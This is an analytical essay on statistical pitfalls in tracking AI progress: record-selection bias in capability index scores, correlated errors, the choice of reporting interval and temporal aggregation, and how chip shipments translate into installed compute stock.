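An index score is an estimate, and the model at the top of a list is more likely than the others to be overestimated. If several models are equally good, the one with the luckiest measurement sets the record. The expected record is then higher than their true capability, and the excess grows with the number of models.

The case of two models is simple enough to work out by hand. Let both have the same true capability and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of σ. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average error is zero on expectation. The difference between the errors has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and the expected size of a normal variable, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Half of this gives

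expected excess for two models = σ / √π ≈ 0.56σ

For n models, the probability that all errors are below x is Φ(x/σ)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean of the largest error is d_nσ, where d_n depends only on n and can be computed numerically. For ten models, d_n is 1.54.

A standard deviation of 1.5 index points is realistic for recent models, since it corresponds to a 90% interval 4.9 points wide, close to the 5.1-point interval for GPT-5.4 Pro. The table gives the resulting bias, both in points and as the time the frontier takes to advance that far, calculated by dividing the bias by 14 points a year. The last column assumes that errors have a correlation of 0.5.

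| Equally capable models | Expected excess, independent errors | Equivalent progress | Expected excess, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points | 22 days | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 45 days | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 60 days | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points | 73 days | 2.0 points |

With ten equally capable models, the best score is about 2.3 points too high on average, or two months of progress. Real models differ in capability, so the bias is usually smaller. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models at the time within about 0.2 units of each other on their original scale. The frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year on that scale, so the first and tenth models were more than four months of progress apart. In the September 2026 table, the best four models are within 1.4 points of each other and the tenth is 5.4 points behind the leader. If four models were equally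 capable, the best score would be 1.5 points too high on average, or about 40 days of progress.

A constant bias would raise the whole frontier without changing its slope, but the bias changes with the number of close competitors. If that number rises from two to ten over two years, the bias grows from 0.8 to 2.3 points, which adds about 0.7 points a year, or 5%, to the measured pace of 14 points a year. A decline in measurement error lowers the measured pace because it shrinks the bias over time. GPT-4's 90% interval is 9.3 points wide, nearly twice as wide as GPT-5.4 Pro's, so a lucky score among the early models could be much further above the model's true score.

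A running maximum also preserves upward errors. If one model's score is three points too high, a better model may fail to set a record, and the frontier stays flat until true progress makes up the difference. The effect is clearest when a single company is measured repeatedly. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate a market in which AI companies respond to benchmark scores. They model reporting by assuming that a company's published score on each benchmark is the highest of its noisy measurements so far. If a company's true ability and measurement error stayed constant over the simulation's 40 rounds, its published score would be expected to end up 2.2 standard deviations too high (arithmetic).

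Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that when a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different levels of thinking effort, the index also uses the highest. This is meant to capture the upper end of what the model can do, and most of the difference between settings is presumably real. But a model tested at five settings has more chances of a lucky result than an older model tested at one. Developers may add more bias by publishing only their best results. Epoch AI limits this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish bad results as well as good ones.

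### Correlated errors

Errors in the estimates for different models are correlated. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a mistake about one benchmark affects the estimate for every model tested on it. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the wide intervals around its time horizons suggest, because the models' performance is correlated.

Suppose that each pair of models has the same error correlation ρ. The error of each model can then be split into two independent parts:

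error of model i = √ρ × σ × common part + √(1 − ρ) × σ × individual part

Both parts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The common part raises or lowers all the models together and cannot affect which one comes first. Only the individual parts compete, so the expected excess is

bias = d_n × σ × √(1 − ρ)

With ten models and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the bias is 2.3 points at a correlation of zero, 1.6 points at 0.5, and 0.7 points at 0.9.

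Correlation reduces this bias, but adding more models does not shrink the error they share, and that error can distort a trend if it changes over time. For example, if newer models are all tested on a group of benchmarks that makes them look better than they are, the end of the trend line will be too high, and testing ten more models on the same benchmarks won't reveal the mistake. On the capabilities index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 set the scale, so they have no error. Both are record models, so the frontier is fixed at two dates. The published intervals for all other models describe their position relative to those two.

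Models from the same company may also share errors. If a company tunes its models closely to popular benchmarks, several of its scores will be too high for the same reason. The number of independent chances to set a lucky record is then closer to the number of companies than to the number of models.

### What a daily series adds

The September table has 18 days with a new record between 14 March 2023 and 9 June 2026. A daily series for the same period has 1,184 values. The other 1,166 come from copying a record forward or drawing a line between two records, so they contain no new measurements.

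Standard statistical software does not know this. It calculates the standard error of a slope, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary with fresh data, as

standard error of b = s / √(Σ(t − mean t)²)

where s is the typical distance between a point and the line. The formula assumes that each point's error is independent of the others. If every point appears 66 times, s stays about the same and the sum under the root becomes 66 times as large, so the standard error falls by a factor of √66, or about 8.

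The two fits from the September table show how misleading this can be. The slope for the 18 record models is 13.6 points a year, with a standard error of 0.88 and a 95% interval from 11.8 to 15.5. The slope for the daily maximum is 12.4, with a standard error of 0.10 and an interval from 12.2 to 12.6 (arithmetic). The daily interval excludes the estimate from the record models, although both fits use the same 18 scores.

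Even the wider interval is too narrow, because some neighbouring errors point in the same direction and so provide less information than independent errors would. The four records from February to June 2024, for example, all lie between 3.5 and 4.2 points below the line, because the pace changed later that year and a single straight line can't follow that change.

One remedy is the block bootstrap. The analyst fits a line to the daily series, calculates each day's distance from it, and cuts these distances into blocks of consecutive days. They then draw blocks at random with replacement until they have a new series of the original length, add it to the fitted line, and fit a new line to the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the slopes gives the uncertainty. Keeping consecutive days together preserves the long stretches in which nothing changed, but only if the blocks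 are much longer than the time a model typically stays at the top. In its April report, Epoch AI similarly removed contiguous blocks of 10% of the daily data, rather than single days, to check whether its results depended on a few observations.

In the September table, a 10% block is 118 days long. That covers two or three of the recent records but only a third of the time GPT-4 held the record. With about ten blocks to draw from, the method gives at best a rough interval.

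A better remedy is to draw models at random with replacement from the full list, recalculate the running maximum, fit the trend and repeat. Epoch AI did this with an earlier dataset of 149 models, 17 of which had set records, and obtained a 90% interval of 13 to 18 points a year for growth after April 2024. Rebuilding the frontier each time allows the set of record models to change. Drawing only from the 17 existing records would treat their record status as certain, even for models that led by a fraction of a point.

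Resampling has a weakness when it is used to estimate a maximum. Each model is missing from about 37% of the samples, so a rebuilt frontier can be lower than the original but never higher. The spread of the slopes is therefore more useful than their average.

Resampling models also leaves their scores unchanged, so it doesn't fully account for measurement error. For the September trend, Epoch AI refitted the frontier in each of 500 bootstrap versions of the index, in which the scores vary. An analyst without these versions can draw new scores from the published intervals, but drawing them independently for each model discards the correlation between errors and exaggerates how often the models change rank.

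## Choosing the reporting interval

A frontier series has a value for every day, but most summaries quote only one per year or quarter. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the way that value is chosen can turn an apparent slowdown into an apparent speed-up. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, the best score was 126.2 at the end of 2023, 142.7 at the end of 2024 and 155.1 at the end of 2025. The frontier therefore gained 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025, so progress seems to have slowed. Averaging the daily frontier over each calendar year instead gives gains of 4.7 points in 2024 and 16.7 in 2025, so the pace of progress seems to have more than tripled. From the end of one June to the next, the gains are 3.8, 17.5 and 15.0 points (all gains are calculated from the table).

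### One jump, counted in different years

Two OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1, cause most of the disagreement. In the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the frontier advanced by 3.0 points a year. o1-mini and o1 then raised it by 12.7 points in 180 days, from 130.0 on 20 June 2024 to 142.7 on 17 December. From o1 to Claude Fable 5, it advanced by 13.4 points a year. The conclusion about 2025 therefore depends mainly on which reporting intervals include the 12.7-point gain.

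| Interval | Gain in each period, in points | Part of the gain due to o1-mini and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end values | 16.5 in 2024; 12.4 in 2025 | 12.7; 0 |
| Annual averages | 4.7 in 2024; 16.7 in 2025 | 2.3; 10.4 |
| June to June | 3.8 to 2024; 17.5 to 2025; 15.0 to 2026 | 0; 12.7; 0 |

Year-end values put the whole jump in 2024, because both models came out before 31 December. An annual average counts a record only for the days it lasts. OpenAI released o1 with 15 days of 2024 left, so its 6.0-point improvement raised that year's average by only 0.2 points. The other 5.8 points appear in the gain for 2025. In general, if a fraction u of the year has passed when a model raises the record by s points, then

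contribution to this year's gain in the average = s × (1 − u)

contribution to next year's gain in the average = s × u

Applying this to every record shows that models from 2024 account for 11.75 of the 16.74 points gained in 2025, and models from 2025 for the other 4.99. If no company had beaten o1 in 2025, the annual average would still have risen by 11.75 points. Economists call this a carry-over effect and allow for it when they interpret annual GDP growth.

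The 2023 average starts on 14 March, when GPT-4 came out. A full-year average would include weaker models, so it would be lower and the gain in 2024 would be larger. But even if the best model of the first ten weeks had scored only 109.7 points, the same as Meta's LLaMA-65B, the gain in 2024 would have been 8.0 points, less than half the gain in 2025.

The two annual figures also cover different periods. The year-end gain for 2025 measures growth between January and December 2025, with a midpoint around 1 July. The gain in the annual average compares all of 2024 with all of 2025, so its midpoint is 1 January 2025. An analyst who labels both figures "growth in 2025" is comparing periods whose midpoints are half a year apart.

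Even with last values, the measured trend depends on which month ends the year. In successive years ending in November, the frontier gained 10.5 points and then 16.4, so progress seems to have sped up. With years ending in December, the gains were 16.5 and then 12.4, so it seems to have slowed. Comparing the last two complete 12-month periods in the table for each possible end month shows a slowdown for nine months and a speed-up for three, September to November.

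### Quarterly and monthly rates

Shorter intervals date the jump more accurately, but they make the rates less stable. From the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, quarterly gains ranged from 2.0 to 6.6 points, or 8 to 27 points a year when multiplied by four. The quarters before that, back to GPT-4, give rates between 0 and 1.3.

Much of this variation comes from how many records fall in each quarter. Suppose that a new record appeared exactly every 48 days, the median gap since February 2024, and that the frontier advanced by 14 points a year. Each record would add 1.84 points, and a 91-day quarter would contain one or two records. The annualised rate would then be either 7.4 or 14.7 points, even though the underlying pace was constant. Real records are less regular. Quarters since early 2024 have contained between one and three records, and the longest gap was 104 days.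 Small errors in dates, such as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, can also move a gain from one quarter to the next.

Measurement error adds to the variation, because annualising multiplies it along with the gain. If different models hold the record at the two ends of an interval of h years, and σ and ρ are again the standard deviation and correlation of their errors, then

standard error of the annualised gain = σ × √(2(1 − ρ)) / h

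With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 1.5 points a year for an annual interval, 3.0 for a half-year and 6.0 for a quarter. The difference between quarterly rates of 10 and 14 points a year may therefore be noise.

Monthly rates are even harder to interpret. In 12 of the 28 months from March 2024 to June 2026, no model set a record and the growth rate was zero. In September 2024, o1-mini alone produced an annualised rate of 80 points. Monthly rates reflect the timing of releases reasonably well, but they are a poor measure of how fast the technology was improving in any month.

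### When the interval makes no difference

If growth is constant, every regular interval gives the same rate. Suppose that a quantity y grows by a factor of e^b each month and that an analyst combines k months into one longer period. The last values of successive periods then differ by a factor of e^(bk). The total for a period that starts in month t is

y_t + y_{t+1} + … + y_{t+k−1} = y_t × (1 + e^b + … + e^(b(k−1)))

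The bracket has the same value for every period, so totals also grow by a factor of e^(bk) per period, as do averages, which are totals divided by k. Choosing between last values, totals and averages therefore changes the level of the series but not its growth rate. Similarly, when an index rises by a steady number of points, its last values and averages gain the same number of points per period.

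Year-end values and annual averages give different growth for the ECI, so its frontier's growth rate must have changed, or the series must contain noise or jumps. The difference alone does not show which of these caused it, and a single jump is enough.

When the growth rate of an exponential quantity changes, the analyst also has to decide whether to average before or after taking logarithms. Suppose a time horizon doubles smoothly during one year and grows eightfold during the next. Averaging the logarithms over each year gives growth by a factor of 4.0 between the two years. Averaging the horizons in minutes gives 4.7, because the long horizons at the end of the second year dominate an arithmetic mean. An analyst who uses logarithms for the trend line should also average the logarithms.

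### Persistence around a trend

Capability scores and computing capacity can stay above or below their trend for months. The simplest model of this behaviour is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

x_t = φ·x_{t−1} + e_t

Here x is the deviation from the trend in a given month, e is a new random shock, and φ is the share of last month's deviation that remains. If φ is 0.9, a deviation shrinks by a tenth each month and halves in 6.6 months.

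Suppose an analyst keeps only every k-th value. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives

x_t = φ^k·x_{t−k} + (e_t + φ·e_{t−1} + … + φ^(k−1)·e_{t−k+1})

The process is still an AR(1), but its coefficient is now φ to the power k. A monthly coefficient of 0.9 becomes 0.73 in quarterly data and 0.28 in yearly data. The shocks also become larger, because each one combines k monthly shocks. In yearly data, their variance is 4.8 times that of the monthly shocks.

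These coefficients all describe the same process. The third root of the quarterly 0.73 and the twelfth root of the yearly 0.28 both give the monthly 0.9, so the analyst makes a mistake only by comparing the raw figures. Deviations have a half-life of 6.6 months in every case, though a coefficient of 0.28 may suggest that they fade faster. Yearly reporting does make the coefficient harder to estimate, because three years of data contain 36 monthly values but only three yearly ones, which is far too few to distinguish 0.28 from zero.

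Averaging produces a different pattern. The table shows the correlation between consecutive periods for the same monthly process, with φ = 0.9 (arithmetic).

| Period | Last value of each period | Average over each period |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Quarter | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Year | 0.28 | 0.47 |

Averages have a higher correlation than last values because averaging removes more of the short-lived variation than of the long-lived. Taking the twelfth root of the correlation therefore gives the correct monthly coefficient for last values but not for averages. For averages, the twelfth root of 0.47 gives a monthly coefficient of 0.94 and a half-life of 11 months, which is two-thirds too long.

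### Correlation created by averaging

Averaging can also produce a pattern that is absent from the original data. In a random walk, each change is independent of all earlier changes. For example, if companies add a random amount to a frontier each month, a fast month does not make the next month more likely to be fast. The changes between year-end values are also independent of each other.

The change between two adjacent averages is a weighted sum of the monthly changes across both periods:

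average in period 2 − average in period 1 = Σ w_j·Δ_j

w_j = min(j, 2k − j) / k, for j = 1, …, 2k − 1

In this formula, Δ_j is the j-th monthly change, counted from the start of the first period. For yearly averages, the weights rise from 1/12 at the start of the first year to 1 at the turn of the year, then fall back to 1/12. Changes near the turn of the year count most, which is why o1 has such a large effect on the 2025 average.

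Each yearly gain therefore draws on two years of monthly changes and shares one of those years with the next gain. The shared months create a correlation. Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, gave the result for a random walk. With k months per period,

correlation between successive changes = (k² − 1) / (2(2k² + 1))

The correlation is the sum of the products of the weights on shared months, (k² − 1)/(6k), divided by the sum of the squared weights within a single change, (2k² + 1)/(3k). It is 0.21 for quarterly averages of monthly data and 0.247 for yearly averages, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of observations in each average grows.

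Averaging produces a correlation of nearly 0.25 between one year's growth and the next, even when fast growth has no tendency to continue. An analyst who sees this correlation in annual data may therefore mistake it for momentum. If progress really had momentum, the correlation would also have to appear in growth calculated from each year's last value, or exceed 0.25 in the averages by more than chance.

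The correlation also affects error estimates. Changes in yearly averages have only about two-thirds of the variance of changes in year-end values. In a long record, an analyst who treats the changes in yearly averages as independent will report a standard error for average growth that is about 18% too small (calculated from the variance ratio). Allowing for the correlation corrects this.

### How the fitted model changes

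Statisticians describe many time series with ARIMA(p, d, q) models. Here p is the number of past values in the equation, d is the number of times the analyst must take differences between neighbouring values to make the series' statistical properties stable, and q is the number of past shocks that enter the equation directly. An AR(1) process is ARIMA(1, 0, 0), and a random walk is ARIMA(0, 1, 0).

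Amemiya and Wu proved in 1972 that totals of an autoregressive process keep the same number of past values but may acquire past shocks. Silvestrini and Veredas (2008), in *Temporal Aggregation of Univariate and Multivariate Time Series Models*, survey the extensions of this result to other models. Neubauer and Filzmoser (2024), in *Rediscovering Bottom-Up*, give the general rule for totals over k periods, which also holds for averages:

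ARIMA(p, d, q) becomes ARIMA(p, d, r)

r ≤ (p(k − 1) + (d + 1)(k − 1) + q) / k, rounded down

A random walk has p = 0, d = 1 and q = 0, so for yearly totals of monthly data, r is at most 22/12, which rounds down to 1. This single past shock produces Working's correlation between neighbouring changes. Totalling or averaging an AR(1) process also adds one past shock, which is why taking a root of the correlation fails. *Finite sample forecasting with estimated temporally aggregated linear processes* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2012) also covers the rule for last values, which adds no past shock to a pure AR(1).

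In a slightly more realistic model, monthly growth is persistent, so a fast month tends to be followed by another. This model, ARIMA(1, 1, 0), has one coefficient to estimate, but its yearly averages follow a model with up to three. The September table contains only two complete year-end gains since GPT-4, which are too few to estimate the yearly model.

*Temporal Aggregation of Univariate Linear Time Series Models* (Silvestrini and Veredas, 2005) recommends estimating a model from the finer data and then calculating the annual model from it. This uses all the observations and lets the analyst update the annual model during the year. For AI capability data, the advice applies only to real observations, not to records carried forward through months without new observations.

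Grigoryeva and Ortega qualify the case for finer data. If the model is known exactly, forecasts of an annual total from monthly data are, on average, at least as accurate as forecasts from annual data. When the analyst has to estimate the model, it can sometimes be better to estimate it from monthly data but forecast from annual totals. The gains they found were moderate, and the method still needs monthly data.

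### What coarse data cannot recover

Aggregating data over time discards information that no later calculation can recover. The year-end scores of 126.2 and 142.7 are consistent with steady growth throughout 2024, a single jump in January or a single jump in December. An annual average rules out some of these paths but leaves many others, and narrowing them further requires more data or an assumption about how progress happens.

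*Parameter Identification and Inference in Discretely Sampled or Temporally Aggregated Autoregressions* (Mlikota, 2026) examines how much an analyst who knows the form of a process can recover from coarse observations. It considers autoregressive models with a known number of past values and assumes unlimited observations. Even then, recording only the last value in each interval can leave two possible sets of parameter values.

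In the simplest case, one monthly process has a φ of 0.9 and another has a φ of −0.9. In the first, a deviation fades slowly. In the second, it changes sign every month, as the average score of new releases might if companies launched flagship models one month and cheaper versions the next. If the analyst keeps every second value, the coefficient is 0.81 for both processes, and with shocks of equal size the resulting data are statistically identical. Yearly sampling also hides the difference because 12 is even, but quarterly sampling preserves it because φ³ is 0.73 for the first process and −0.73 for the second.

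Two-month totals show whether φ is positive or negative. Within each total, neighbouring months nearly cancel in the alternating process and reinforce each other in the persistent one. The correlation between successive totals is 0.855 for a φ of 0.9 and −0.045 for a φ of −0.9 (arithmetic). Averages contain the same information as totals, so they are also better than last values for finding the sign of φ.

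Models that use more past values can include cycles, and more candidate models then fit the coarse data. Mlikota argues that the full set of correlations eliminates all of them except the true model and, when the data give the last value of each interval and the interval is an even number of periods, a version of it in which the deviations alternate in sign. If the data give totals instead, only the true model should remain. The paper proves these claims for some cases, including intervals of two periods, and finds no exception in 120,000 computer-generated cases, but the general claims are still conjectures.

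These results are a best case for AI data. They assume that the process has a stable average once any trend is removed, that its coefficients never change, and that observations arrive at regular intervals. A capability frontier with irregular releases and changes of pace doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions, so reconstructing monthly progress from annual figures requires relying much more on assumptions.

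Mlikota also finds that coarser data can give a more precise estimate when the number of observations is fixed. For an AR(1) with a φ of 0.9, sampled at the end of each interval, the best interval is eight periods. The standard error is then a little over half of what it would be with the same number of consecutive observations (arithmetic), because consecutive values of a persistent series are so similar that each adds little information. But collecting the same number of observations at this interval takes eight times as long. If the length of the record is fixed, as it is for AI, coarser sampling always discards information.

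### Compute and capability: which came first?

The interval can also change the apparent order of events. Suppose an increase in a company's training compute improves its best model six months later. In annual data, the improvement appears in the same year if compute increases between January and June, and in the next year if it increases between July and December. The six-month delay therefore appears as either zero or one year.

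Averages over long periods hide short delays. Suppose capability y responds to compute x one month later, with strength a:

y_t = a·x_{t−1} + e_t

Averaging this equation over a period of k months gives

average y = a × (average x − (last x − last x of the previous period) / k) + average e

If x and y are deviations from stable trends, the correction for the delay shrinks as k grows. Compute and capability then seem to move at the same time, although capability always moves after compute. Dong, Dai and colleagues (2024) derive this result for several variables at once in *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance*. They see an advantage in it, because over long enough periods, methods designed for data without delays can still identify which variables influence each other, although the length of the delay is lost.

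At intermediate intervals, averages can suggest an influence in the wrong direction. Consider a case in which compute is an AR(1) with a φ of 0.9 and capability simply equals compute one month earlier. Capability has no effect on compute. An analyst with quarterly averages who tries to predict next quarter's compute from this quarter's compute and capability will nevertheless obtain, in a large sample,

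predicted compute = 1.61 × compute this quarter − 0.83 × capability this quarter

Including capability raises the share of variation explained from 65% to 69% (arithmetic) because capability contains information about the timing of compute within the quarter. If average compute is higher than average capability, compute ended the quarter higher than it was just before the quarter began, so it will probably start the next quarter high. The analyst could mistakenly conclude that better models cause companies to reduce their computing power. With values from the last month of each quarter, the coefficient on capability would be zero, because this quarter's compute would already contain all the information useful for the prediction.

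Aggregating compute and capability in different ways can reverse the order in which they appear to rise. Suppose compute jumps by ten units on 1 September 2024 and capability jumps by ten points on 1 December. If the analyst uses annual averages for compute, 3.3 units of the increase appear in 2024 and 6.7 in 2025. If the analyst uses year-end values for capability, all ten points appear in 2024. Most of the rise in compute then appears a year after the rise in capability, even though compute rose three months earlier.

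Analysts can easily mix year-end and full-year figures by accident, because benchmark summaries often quote the best model at the end of the year, while companies report spending for the whole year. To find out which series moves first, analysts should summarise both in the same way. Using the individual dates of models and data centres is better still, because aggregation loses information about timing.

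### A rule for choosing the interval

An analyst can fit a trend line without a reporting interval, because least squares can use each model at its own date. The analyst does need one to publish growth by period or to combine capability data with a series available only by quarter or year. Which interval to choose depends on how often records appear and what the analyst wants to find out.

The release cadence sets a lower limit. A reasonable rule of thumb is

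shortest useful interval = 4 × typical gap between records

If the interval spans four median gaps between records, one record more or less changes the expected count by about a quarter. The interval should also be longer than the longest recent gap, so that it rarely contains no record. For the ECI frontier since 2024, four median gaps make 192 days, which supports half-yearly figures but not quarterly ones. Anthropic's own records have appeared about every 72 days since June 2024, so its growth should be measured over about 290 days, or in practice a year. Even annual figures are too frequent for the long period when GPT-4 held the top position.

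The question being studied sets an upper limit on the reporting interval. The interval should be no more than half as long as the delay or temporary change of pace it is meant to detect. A six-month delay between compute and capability therefore calls for quarterly data or finer. The ECI frontier supports only half-yearly figures, which are too coarse to detect such a delay, so the analyst has to compare individual models instead.

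The choice of summary also depends on the question. The last value is right for showing what the best model could do by a certain date. An average is better for comparing capability with something that accumulates over the year, such as usage or revenue, because it reflects the models customers had available during the year.

The analyst should then move the boundaries and repeat the calculation. From the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2026, the frontier's half-yearly gains, expressed as annual rates, were 7.6, 25.3, 9.7, 15.1 and 14.8 points. If the half-years start in April and October instead, the rates from April 2024 onward are 20.3, 16.0, 10.7 and 17.1 points. Both versions show growth falling from a peak in 2024 to a low in 2025 and then recovering. With the error sizes assumed above, the fall is two to three times its standard error in both versions, but the recovery is only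 about as large as its standard error.

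## Compute data: shipments, installed stock and training runs

In a January 2026 headline, Epoch AI reported that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. In October, it reported in a *Data Insights* headline that new global AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. The longer doubling time does not by itself show that growth slowed, because the first headline describes the total stock of chips, which Epoch AI found had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the second describes the capacity added each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

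### Chip shipments and fiscal quarters

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates the company's shipments by dividing its revenue by estimated prices. To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e), based on how many 8-bit operations per second each can perform compared with Nvidia's H100. A Google TPU v7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e. For most of the estimates, the upper end of the 90% interval is about twice the lower end.

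As with METR's time horizons, an error that mainly affects the newest values changes the growth rate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents, Huang's figures imply about 8% more total capacity than the model's. The model's estimate is lower than Huang's figure only for the newer chips, so it may understate recent growth.

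Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. Its revenue from AI computing products was $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023, $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, growing 3.4-fold and then 2.6-fold. The 3.4-fold increase took place almost entirely in calendar 2023, so an analyst who treats fiscal 2024 as calendar 2024 dates it nearly a year late. Adding Nvidia's figures to those of a company that reports by calendar year, for the same numbered year, also combines sales from different periods.

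Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming that sales were constant within each fiscal quarter. Its estimate for October to December is therefore one-third of Nvidia's sales for August to October plus two-thirds of its sales for November to January. If shipments grow steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year, every quarter's estimate is only 0.6% too high (own calculation). The method is less accurate when a new chip starts shipping. If Nvidia first ships a chip in January, the method places two-thirds of that quarter's shipments in November and December. This probably explains why Epoch AI's table lists 6,106 Hopper chips for July to September 2022, although the first shipments came late that year.

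Nvidia's figures begin on 31 January 2022, so the first calendar quarter contains only two months of sales. Shipments appear to rise by 53% in the following quarter, but scaling the first quarter up to three months reduces the rise to 2%.

The table adds other designers later, which creates false growth. The last quarter of 2023 includes only Nvidia and Google and totals 534,000 H100e. The next quarter adds AMD, Amazon and Huawei and totals 925,000, an apparent increase of 73%. The combined total for Nvidia and Google grew by 30% (all calculated from the table). Adding up these shipments to estimate installed stock also overstates growth in 2024, because the sum leaves out everything that AMD, Amazon and Huawei sold before then.

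### Year-on-year and quarter-on-quarter growth

Companies usually compare a quarter's sales with the same quarter a year earlier. This removes seasonal patterns but is slow to show changes in the growth rate. For the computing power of Nvidia's shipments, the table compares this year-over-year growth with annualized quarterly growth (the ratio to the previous quarter, raised to the fourth power), both calculated from Epoch AI's estimates.

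| Quarter | Shipments, thousand H100e | Growth on the previous quarter, annualised | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 212 | 28-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Q3 2023 | 343 | 6.9-fold | 4.6-fold |
| Q4 2023 | 450 | 3.0-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Q1 2024 | 571 | 2.6-fold | 6.2-fold |
| Q2 2024 | 682 | 2.0-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Q3 2024 | 832 | 2.2-fold | 2.4-fold |

The quarterly rate peaked in the second quarter of 2023, when H100 sales took off, and then fell sharply. The year-on-year rate kept rising until the first quarter of 2024 because it combines the last four quarterly growth factors by multiplication, and these still included the early surge. An analyst using only the year-on-year figures would have seen growth speeding up for nine months after it had begun to slow.

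Quarterly rates have the opposite weakness, since one product launch can dominate them. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth in a year. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful chips, which cannot happen every quarter.

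A trend line that ends just before a new chip generation arrives will tend to be too flat. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in worldwide compute additions has slowed further since 2024, though the slowdown is not statistically significant. It could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which had not contributed to recorded sales by the fiscal quarter ending in July 2026.

### From capital spending to computing power

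Capital spending figures come straight from company accounts, but they measure dollars. To turn their growth into growth in computing power, the analyst needs to know how much more computing power each dollar buys:

growth in new capacity = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar

The largest cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the computing power per dollar of the chips bought each quarter has risen by 49% a year on average since 2023. Multiplying these annual growth factors (1.70 × 1.49) gives 2.5, which matches the growth in shipments. The match is partly luck, because Epoch AI also uses a lower figure of about 30% a year for improvements in cost-effectiveness, which gives 2.2. The calculation also assumes that chips make up a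 constant share of capital spending, which includes buildings and power equipment.

Spending figures for the current year are usually plans, and companies revise them. Suppose a company spent $60 billion last year and announces a plan in February to spend $100 billion this year. In July, after spending $45 billion, it raises the plan to $115 billion. Planned annual growth rises from 67% to 92%. The revision raises the full-year plan by 15%, but all of the increase falls in the second half, where planned spending rises by 27%, from $55 billion to $70 billion. An analyst studying whether plans are growing faster should compare this February's plan with last February's. Comparing it with last year's final result mixes real growth with the company's habit of planning too low or too high.

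### How the installed stock lags behind shipments

The stock contains chips from many years, so its growth responds slowly when shipments change pace. If no chips retire,

growth factor of the stock = 1 + g × s

Here g is the growth factor of yearly shipments, and s is the share of the start-of-year stock that arrived during the previous year.

Suppose yearly shipments have doubled for a long time and the latest year's shipments were one unit. Earlier years contributed a half, a quarter and so on, so the stock is two units, and half of it is less than a year old. Shipments now start to quadruple each year:

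| Year | Shipments | Stock at year-end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.0-fold |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 3.0-fold |
| 2 | 16 | 22 | 3.7-fold |
| 3 | 64 | 86 | 3.9-fold |

Shipments change pace once, at the start of year 1, but growth in the stock increases for three years in a row. An analyst who has only the stock data could mistake this for continuing acceleration in shipments.

Recent data show the same delay after a slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while additions were 2.7 times as large as in 2024. From these two figures, we can calculate that the stock grew 3.9-fold in 2024 and will grow 2.7-fold in 2026 if additions grow 2.5-fold that year. Annual growth in the stock would then fall from 3.9-fold to 3-fold to 2.7-fold, although growth in additions would hardly change between 2025 and 2026. Most of the decline is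 a delayed effect of 2023, when quarterly additions were growing roughly sixfold a year. The gaps in coverage before 2024 probably exaggerate the decline. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the stock grew 2.6-fold in a year.

### Retirement and installation

The calculation so far assumes that chips last forever. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years, but it also leaves out retirements because most of the stock is too young for them to matter much. If shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, the true stock is 6.4% smaller than the sum of all past shipments when every chip retires after exactly three years, and 0.4% smaller when every chip retires after six (own calculation). As long as growth is constant, this percentage stays the same, so the sum of past shipments grows at the same rate as the true stock.

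When old chips are retired, growth in the installed stock responds faster to a change in shipment growth. In the earlier example, if chips last three years, the stock grows 3.1-fold in the first year, 3.8-fold in the second and 4.0-fold in the third, when its growth rate matches that of shipments.

Retirement matters most if shipments stop growing. Suppose shipments grow 2.5-fold a year for a long time and then stay flat. The sum of past shipments grows by 60%, 38% and 27% over the next three years and continues to rise after that. If chips last three years, the true stock grows by 54% and 25% in the first two years and then stops growing, because each year's new chips only replace old ones. A dataset without retirements would therefore overstate growth in the third year by 27 percentage points.

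Chips also take time to get from the seller to a working data centre. By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

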